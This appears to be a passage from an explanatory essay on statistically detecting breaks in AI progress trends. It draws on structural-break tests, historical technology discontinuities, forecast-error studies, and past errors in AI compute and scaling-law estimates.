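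The choice between these tests can greatly change the result. In the invented series of eight time horizons, the first seven fit the trend line closely and the last was twice the line's value. If the errors are normal, a miss that large happens by chance about one time in a thousand. Andrews's approach doesn't assume any particular distribution, so it can use only the fact that the last residual is the largest of eight, which happens by chance one time in eight. Nearly all of the apparent certainty comes from assuming normal errors, which is a poor assumption for time horizons because a few hard tasks can double an estimate.

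### A broken trend can pass for a random walk

So far we have assumed that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, but deviations may also last. In a *random walk with drift*, each score equals the previous score plus an average gain plus a random shock, so every shock carries over into all later scores. AI progress could plausibly behave like this, because later models can still use a lucky discovery.

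A series with independent errors around a trend can look like one whose shocks accumulate, but the two require different forecasts. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, with a random error each month that has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, a score 7 points off the trend line after a year is 3.5 standard deviations away, which would be surprising. If the shocks accumulate, their standard deviation after a year is 2 × √12, or 6.9 points, so the same score is only about one standard deviation away.

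Economists in the 1980s had tests to distinguish random walks from fluctuations around a trend, and concluded that most of the main US economic series were random walks. Perron showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) that a single break in the trend could make those tests give the wrong result. A straight line fitted across a break leaves long runs of residuals on the same side, which look like shocks that never fade. When Perron allowed for one break, at the crash of 1929 or, for a postwar series, at the oil shock of 1973, 11 of 14 series looked like fluctuations around a broken trend rather than random walks.

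A random walk can also look like a trend with a break. It can stay far from any straight line for long periods, so two lines often fit it much better than one, even though its average rate of gain never changes. Critics pointed out that Perron had picked the break dates after looking at the history. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews instead estimated the dates from the data and raised the threshold for rejecting a random walk accordingly. The evidence against random walks then weakened for many of the series.

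*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among the three major advances of the previous fifteen years, but these tests need long series. With only fifteen frontier models, a forecaster has to rely mostly on outside knowledge to judge whether a deviation is likely to last.

### How long a doubling of the pace takes to show

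Suppose that an index has risen 15 points a year for a long time and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. A new model comes out every month, and each score has an independent random error of 2 points. After m releases, the standard error of the new slope is

12 × 2 / √(m(m² − 1)/12) points a year

If the forecaster knows the date of the break, a result is significant at the 5% level when the estimated slope differs from the old one by at least 1.96 standard errors. If the forecaster has to search for the date, the difference must be at least about 2.95 standard errors, the square root of Andrews's threshold of 8.68 for a change in one parameter. The following chances are approximate and assume that the forecaster already knows the old slope and the size of the noise.

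| Releases since the change | Standard error of the new slope | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 14% | 2% |
| 4 | 10.7 | 29% | 6% |
| 6 | 5.7 | 74% | 37% |
| 9 | 3.1 | over 99% | 97% |
| 12 | 2.0 | over 99% | over 99% |

A forecaster would almost certainly miss a doubling in the pace of AI progress three months after it began, but it would be obvious after a year. Failing to detect a break in the first few months is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

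The first confident announcements of an acceleration are also likely to exaggerate it. After three releases, an estimated increase is significant only if it is at least 33 points a year, so a forecaster who detected the acceleration then would report a slope of 48 or more when the true slope is 30.

Elapsed time matters more than the number of models. Going from six monthly releases to twelve cuts the standard error by a factor of almost three, while doubling the number of releases within the same six months would cut it only by a factor of about 1.4. The longer time span partly makes up for the slow arrival of real records. On Epoch AI's index, thirteen reasoning models set records in 21 months. At that pace, six records would take almost nine months, but the standard error would be 3.3, compared with 5.7 for six monthly releases.

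A forecaster can also get an answer sooner by assuming that the trend bent without jumping. The new line must then start where the old one ended, which cuts the standard error after three releases from 17 to 6.4. But under this assumption, a one-off jump of 4 points with no change of pace will look like an extra 21 points a year. Early in a supposed acceleration, a forecaster therefore has to choose between a quick test and one that can tell a level shift from a slope change.

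### Why record-setters make poor data

All these calculations assume independent errors of equal size, and frontier series break both assumptions. Only record-setting models join the series, so those with lucky errors are more likely to be included, and the errors are no longer centred on zero. A very lucky record is also harder to beat, so a gap follows and the next record is probably lucky too, which means the errors are not independent.

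This selection can create a trend even when the models don't improve. Suppose every score has an error of 2 points. If developers release one serious model a quarter, the best score is right on average. If they release ten equally good models a quarter, the best score is about 3 points too high on average. If the number of models grew from one to ten a quarter within a year, the frontier would rise by those 3 points, which is a fifth of the year's progress in the example above.

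The errors also vary in size. The earliest and newest scores are the noisiest, and they are at the ends of the series, where noise affects the slope most. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, identify two conditions that make Andrews's thresholds unreliable: unequal noise and an explanatory variable that changes slowly and persistently, as the date does. They recommend a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its own date and randomly changes its sign or size, so that noisy periods stay noisy in the artificial series.

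That handles unequal noise but not the selection of records. A forecaster would have to account for selection by simulating all the models, keeping only those that set records, and running the test on those.

### A simulated acceleration

In the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues tested how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration, using artificial data in which they knew when the acceleration began. In a typical run, 600 simulated models come out between 2020 and 2030. Their underlying capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of 30 simulated benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. The simulation scores each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards scores too close to 0% or 100%.

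Ho and colleagues then hid the true capabilities, estimated them from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the results, mainly for the frontier models. They counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded a chosen multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Whether the pace rose twofold or eightfold made surprisingly little difference.

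Two to three months is much quicker than you would expect from the table above, partly because the imaginary world has better data. It has 60 models a year instead of 12, and in the example settings the error in each model's estimated capability equals about one month of progress instead of 1.6. The method also declares a break more readily, because it checks the ratio of two slopes without testing whether chance could have produced it.

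That low bar produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there's a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and the method is certain to detect a doubling. After an alarm, that chance should rise only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that techniques designed for repeated testing would do better. Rerunning a test after every release creates the same problem as searching over dates, since each run is another chance for a false alarm.

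On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set, so it didn't count as a detection under their rule. The near miss reflects the choice of threshold more than the pace of AI progress, because no one would change a forecast over the difference between 1.95 and 2. The result also isn't independent support for Epoch AI's later finding of a bend in April 2024, since both estimates use largely the same benchmark scores.

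### A sharper break in research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a much stronger result. It measures how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, a skill Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste. The model under test describes an experiment but never writes code. A separate AI agent runs the experiment and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. There are eight tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip, and human experts worked under the same limits.

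The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a line to the log of the multiplier for 17 frontier models. A single line explained 82% of the variation, with residuals that were positive at both ends and negative in the middle. They then ran Chow's test at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and two separate lines explained 96% of the variation. These percentages are enough to check the statistic roughly:

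F ≈ [(0.96 − 0.82) / 2] / [(1 − 0.96) / 13] ≈ 23

Rounding in the percentages accounts for the difference. The bootstrap, with 3,000 artificial series, gave odds of less than one in a thousand. Before the break, the multiplier took 14.0 months to double. Afterward it took only 3.0.

The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts at them, and they searched for the break date again each time because that date is also an estimate. It fell on 11 December in only 48% of the resamples, and on the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Fixing the date at 11 December would have given an interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months, which is about a quarter narrower but ignores the uncertainty about the date. The full interval is very wide for a forecaster. Over a year, a doubling time of 5.0 months means fivefold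 growth, and one of 1.7 months means more than 130-fold.

Other checks support the break. Jaffe and Sherburn changed how they compared models with the experts, required the two lines to meet, and left out some of the data. At least 91% of the resamples still had a significant break in every version except the one that left out the two newest models, where 82% did. They also included frontier models that didn't set records on the test (GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2), which avoids some of the selection problem. The weakest part is the old trend, which is based on six models from two and a half years.

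But a second measure from the same attempts has no significant break. It compares a model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how much computing either used. This measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Its largest F was 7.2, also on 11 December. That would be significant at the 5% level by Andrews's table, but the bootstrap produced a value at least that large 12% of the time, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a real but smaller break.

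The two measures can differ because a small gain in the final score may save a lot of computing. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the experts but needed less than half the computing to match them. Late in an attempt, many hours of work add little because most of the easy improvements are gone, so a model that does slightly better from the start is many hours ahead. Some of the break in the multiplier could come from converting score into time. Time saved may still be the more useful measure for forecasting how fast AI can do research.

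### What a significant break leaves open

A high F shows that one straight line fits the data badly, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the laboratory had switched to an easier test after the ninth quarter in its series of sixteen scores, adding 5 points to every later score. F at that date would rise from 4.56 to 20.4, well past any threshold, even though the models had not changed.

A curve with no break can also produce a large F statistic. Sixteen points on a quadratic, split in the middle, give an F of 96. Zivot simulated a series of 200 observations whose slope drifted slightly at random at each step. The search for a break returned a sup-F of 113 and dated the break to observation 77, although nothing special had happened there.

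A longer series doesn't solve this problem, because it will make the F-statistic larger whether the cause is the measure, the curve or a real change in AI progress. To tell these causes apart, a forecaster has to compare specific alternatives, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves, or get evidence from outside the series, such as old models' results on new tasks.

Every model in TasteVal faced the same tasks and worked with the same coding agent, so a change of test can't explain the break. Faster general progress can't fully explain it either, because the trend still broke at GPT-5.2 when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the date. The multiplier went from doubling every 15.7 index points to doubling every 4.6. But they compared the two-line fit only with a single line, and a smoothly accelerating curve would also leave residuals from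 a single line that are high at both ends and low in the middle. Their data show that experimental taste is improving much faster than it was in 2024, but not whether the acceleration began in December 2025 or had been building for some time.

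## How often technologies jump off their trends

Whether to believe an apparent break depends partly on how likely a break was beforehand. An alarm from Ho and colleagues' method would at best raise a 10% prior probability of a break to about 23%, and a 1% prior to less than 3%. A series of fifteen AI models is too short to estimate that prior, so forecasters look at the history of other technologies.

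### Ten jumps of more than a century

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group collected about ninety suggestions from readers, friends, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. It found usable data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs.

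They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same formula applies to the logs of the values. Subtracting the elapsed years means catching up after a long pause doesn't count as a jump.

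The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. Many came from trends too noisy or sparse for a jump to be surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each one clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if so. Fourteen jumps were both robust and longer than a century, and ten events produced them:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
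|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, launched 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
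| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of this kind. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) had called the base rate "extremely low". In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, who led the larger study, concluded that jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

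### From 35 to 93 kelvin in a year

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K). By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average gain of 0.41 K a year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, a ceramic then raised it to 93 K in 1987:

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

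The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. If we assume the record grew by a constant percentage, it rose 2.9% a year from 4.2 K to 35 K, and the same discovery was a jump of only 34 years. In ship size, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola fitted to Royal Navy ships. That hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

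A forecaster in 1987 who treated the new superconductor as a one-off level shift would have predicted a record of about 95 K for 1993. By then the record had passed 130 K, a gain of at least 6 K a year. (AI Impacts gives the new rate as 5.7 K a year, but that figure starts from the 1986 record and so includes the jump itself.) The slope changed along with the level because researchers had found a new class of materials, and one good ceramic quickly led to others.

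### Why these trends jumped

Some of the ten jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set an Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, planes were about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first plane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone who tracked the speed and range of planes separately could have predicted the jump, just as knowing a model's accuracy per step makes it possible to predict a jump on an all-or-nothing test.

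Jumps were also much more common on measures that weren't the main point of a product. The 16 trends in "product features", such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The German army accepted lower accuracy and a smaller payload so that the Paris Gun could fire shells 25 miles into the air and frighten Parisians. Earlier gunmakers may have had no reason to shoot that high.

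A broad capability index should probably jump less often than a single benchmark. One reason, given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that when progress on one subproblem can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is a sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel. The paper also accepts that a new technique could bring a sudden improvement with its own scaling law. Neither of the two AI trends in the historical study, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress, although chess programs were four years ahead of their trend in 2008.

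### Which way the count is biased

The researchers' 32% is too high for technology in general because they looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges this and explains that the aim was to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, not how frequent they are. In the main study, the researchers call their figures a loose upper bound.

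Nuño Sempere tried to remove the bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere judged that 12 of them had a "big" jump. Sempere then assumed that about a third of those would pass the stricter test for large, robust jumps, which leaves four, or 8%, and rounded this to 10%. The sample is better, but the result is rough because Sempere mostly relied on a quick reading of Wikipedia and based the one-third on the 32% in the biased study. A commenter who had worked on that study replied that broad categories such as robotics contain many technologies, so a category can easily include one jump even if jumps are rare.

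The choice of measure can bias the count of jumps in either direction. The first Atlantic telegraph was a huge advance for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts left out measures invented just to show a jump. It still favoured measures that seemed likely to jump, which pushes the count up, but it also required a clear earlier trend, which pushes the count down. Sempere objects that this requirement excludes the fall in book prices after the printing press.

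Sparse data usually create false jumps. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years, mostly because the crew already knew where they were going. With more crossings to compare, the slow first voyage would not have been a record. This case is not labeled "robust". Missing data can also hide real jumps, because measuring a jump requires at least two earlier points. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

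A bigger difficulty is choosing whether to measure the rate of jumps per year or per data point. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, but this counts many centuries in which little happened. The average chance per new data point was 1.4%. Thirteen reasoning models set records on Epoch AI's index in 21 months. For that period, the yearly rate gives a 0.2% chance of a large jump, and the rate per data point gives 17%. Neither is a good estimate for AI, but the second at least accounts for how quickly new models arrive.

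### Small jumps are ordinary

The historical study also concerns much larger jumps than those people debate in AI. The jump at o1-mini was worth about nine months of earlier progress, and the one attributed to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 is also measured in months. At a doubling time of seven months, a ten-year jump would lengthen a one-hour time horizon to about 70 years of full-time work, so AI could make a jump that is dramatic by any practical standard and still fall short of the study's threshold.

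There is better evidence on smaller jumps, from data that were not selected for dramatic changes. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracked 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. It counted an advance when the frontier improved by a factor of at least 1.26 between observations, which happened in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. Adding twenty facts about the market, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers, made the paper's predictions of the next advance worse.

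In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied more closely, the first year of an advance supplied 79% of the gain over three years. Each three-year period had to begin with a large advance, so the first year would supply a disproportionate share of the gain even if advances were randomly timed. The 79% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that a pause follows a jump.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found that records come in bursts. They studied nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1, including 385 AI tasks with more than 10,000 algorithms. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one. If records were independent, the typical deviation in their number would grow roughly with the square root of the expected number, so expecting four times as many records would double it. Yin and Wang found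 that it grows about fourfold. Several AI records in quick succession are therefore weaker evidence of a new era than they would be if records arrived independently. (Yin and Wang count attempts, not months, so more attempts per month could still speed up progress on the calendar.)

### How surprising is a given miss?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, didn't look for jumps. They asked how far simple forecasts of technology costs usually miss, whatever the reason. They treated the log of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so shocks never fade. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error τ years ahead is then

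K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from new shocks adding up. The second comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. (When the forecaster has to estimate K too, the whole expression is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), if errors are measured in units of the estimated K.)

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at many dates in the past and forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, polyester and beer. They used six years of data for each forecast and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks tended to spill over into the following year. Allowing a fraction θ of each shock to do so changes the expected squared error to

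K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well.

For solar panels, they had 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and K = 0.15. Suppose the price turns out to be half the forecast:

| Years ahead | Typical error | Chance that the price is half the forecast or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | 7% |
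| 10 | factor of 2.1 | 17% |
| 17 | factor of 2.8 | 25% |

A miss that would be astonishing after one year is unremarkable after ten, even if nothing about the process has changed.

Applying this to AI takes some guesswork, because K is hard to estimate from a short series. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in natural logs. METR's old doubling time of 207 days is a rate of 1.22, so K would be about 0.95. With six years of data, the horizon after one year would then be at least twice the forecast about one time in four. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in early 2026 exceeded the forecast by about that much. But this estimate of K is based on the costs of other products, and time horizons may be steadier. If K were 0.3, a miss that large would happen less than 2% of the time.

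Farmer and Lafond didn't model structural breaks separately, but their data contain several, so their forecast errors already include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Their forecasts also improved when they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested. If slopes changed often, old data would be misleading and a short history would work better.

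Their sample probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

Adding a missing variable doesn't necessarily fix a bad forecast either. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production instead of the date. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a date-based forecast missed badly, the production-based forecast usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

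### When clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k, it switches k times as fast, and its power and area both fall by a factor of k². A chip can therefore hold k² times as many transistors, all running faster, without producing more heat per square millimetre. With k at 1.4, each new generation of chips had twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock.

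This pattern, called *Dennard scaling*, ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could hardly fall any further. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off. If engineers kept shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed at a fixed voltage, each transistor would use as much power as before in half the area, and heat per square millimetre would double every generation. Three Intel chips show what followed:

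| Chip | Year | Top clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 | 1989 | 25 MHz | 1.2 million |
| Pentium 4 | 2004 | 3.8 GHz | 125 million |
| Core i7-5960X | 2014 | 3.5 GHz | 2.6 billion |

Between 1989 and 2004, processor clock speed doubled every 2.1 years and the number of transistors on a chip every 2.2. Clock speed then fell below its trend, which would have passed 100 GHz by 2014. The number of transistors kept growing at nearly the same rate, doubling every 2.3 years over the next decade. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which mainly helped programs that could split up their work.

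Before 2004, either series would have been a good enough measure of chip progress. They diverged because only clock speed depended on voltages continuing to fall, so a forecaster who tracked voltage would have had some warning. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) similarly recommends forecasting the parts of an energy technology's cost separately, because they have followed different trends.

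### Level shifts and slope changes

The historical study's formula counts only progress that arrives early, so it would miss the end of Dennard scaling. Its 88 jumps are therefore upward level shifts, and nobody has made a comparable count of slope changes. Grace noticed at a glance that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate at some point, but some of those histories cover thousands of years, so this can't be turned into a yearly probability. Hanson's jumps between economic growth modes may be the largest slope changes, but there are only two of them.

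For AI, a jump worth a few months of progress needs no special explanation, but one worth decades would be very unusual. A change in the rate of progress deserves a low prior in any particular year, judging by how much older data improved Farmer and Lafond's forecasts. That prior should rise after a confirmed jump, because in 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, at least one change coincided with a jump.

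A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know what share of jumps bring a change in the rate of progress. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 (70%) had at least one jump that did. But those 20 trends had 88 jumps in total, so if each of the 14 had only one such jump, the share of jumps would be 16%. Grace recommends checking the pattern before relying on it.

The faster pace may not last, either. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians set four more height records within about a century, the last at 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

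## What past failures of AI forecasts turned out to be

The history of technology shows roughly how often trends jump, but not how often a surprised forecaster has made a mistake. Failed AI forecasts are better evidence of that, because in several cases someone later worked out what went wrong.

### Training compute that doubled every 3.4 months

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. That is a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it could last several more years, since even the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million. In July 2018, Carey's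 *Interpreting AI compute trends* worked out what would follow if experiments kept growing that fast.

In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's trend for training compute would have meant about 550-fold growth in the 31 months between them.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, reconciled the two findings using a larger dataset of 123 systems. When they fitted a line to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had measured its own period quite accurately. Next they separated out the "large-scale" models, which used far more compute than other models of their time. These begin with AlphaGo in late 2015. The doubling times, in months, were:

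| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Both periods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

In the top row, compute seems to have grown more slowly over the whole period than in either half because there is a drop between the two fitted lines. The line for the first period, OpenAI's, ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line for the second starts at about 5×10¹⁹, twenty times lower. The AlphaGo family's very large training runs came at the very end of the first period and pulled up the end of its line. Without the large-scale models, the drop is fivefold.

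The same outliers can also make later growth look slower if they come near the start of a series, as the AlphaGo models do in one that starts in 2016. Among record-setting models since 2016, Sevilla and colleagues found that leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero narrowed the 95% interval for growth from 0.3–1.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.3–0.6. Other choices of date hardly mattered. Starting the modern era in 2012 instead of 2010 changed the doubling time from 5.6 months to 5.7.

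Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend slowed a little after 2017, or whether a few companies started spending far more on flagship projects around 2016, creating a second group of models well above the first. They prefer the second explanation, partly because AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million. But they picked out the large-scale models by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match, and they acknowledge that the data allow other readings.

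If they are right, OpenAI fitted one line to two groups of models and mistook a jump in level between them for a fast growth rate. The error was then in the fitted curve, although a real change in spending led to it. The diagnosis took three years and nine months, and in early 2022 a projection of training costs by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser still started from the 3.4-month figure.

The new analysis also had a weak spot. It put the doubling time for the compute of large-scale models at 9.9 months, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1, and with the caveat that this apparent slowdown might be noise. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, or doubling times of 4.6 to 6.0 months. Epoch AI's estimate covers only language models, but the difference is large. Extended from AlphaGo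 Zero to July 2025, OpenAI's trend gives a training run about 50,000 times as large as Grok 4's, and the 9.9-month trend gives one about a fifth as large.

### A scaling law bent by small models

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) on D tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 6ND operations. Researchers usually assume that the best model size grows as a power of the compute budget, C:

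best N ∝ Cᵃ

If the best model size grows with training compute C as Cᵃ, the best amount of training text D grows as C¹⁻ᵃ. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) put a at 0.73 and recommended very large models trained on relatively little data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) put it at about 0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed Kaplan et al. would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. A developer who followed Hoffmann et al. would increase both about 3.2-fold. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model sizes differ by a factor of about five.

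Developers had largely followed the earlier advice. They trained GPT-3, Gopher and several other models, which had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, more than seven points above Gopher.

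That result showed that the older exponent was wrong, but not why. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same very long schedule in every run, so it had barely fallen by the end of the short runs.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They approximated the 2020 setup, corrected one thing at a time and measured the exponent on two collections of text:

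| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then corrected for the effects of batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.)

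The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the final setup reached the Chinchilla exponent without lowering the learning rate. Counting the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a prediction of the next token, mattered much more. Leaving it out underestimates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest.

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the estimated best data size was too large at small compute budgets and grew too slowly as budgets increased. The batch size was also too large for small models, which finished training after only a few hundred steps.

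In the same month, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently traced much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with the older counting rule and small models, they got exponents close to Kaplan and colleagues'. The two papers give the causes somewhat different weight, but both describe errors that were proportionally largest for small models and so changed the line's slope. An error of the same proportion at every size would only have moved the line up or down.

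Chinchilla's analysis had an error too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The last estimate came from fitting this equation for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which gives a = β/(α + β)

In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the exponent for how the best model size grows with training compute, and one of their methods gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, when the study had probably used fewer than 500. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, repeated the fit and got 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

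The original code averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. It also stopped early on each resample of the data, so the estimates hardly varied and the interval came out far too narrow. The paper also printed β as 0.28 when the fit had given 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone changes the data term of the equation by 13%.

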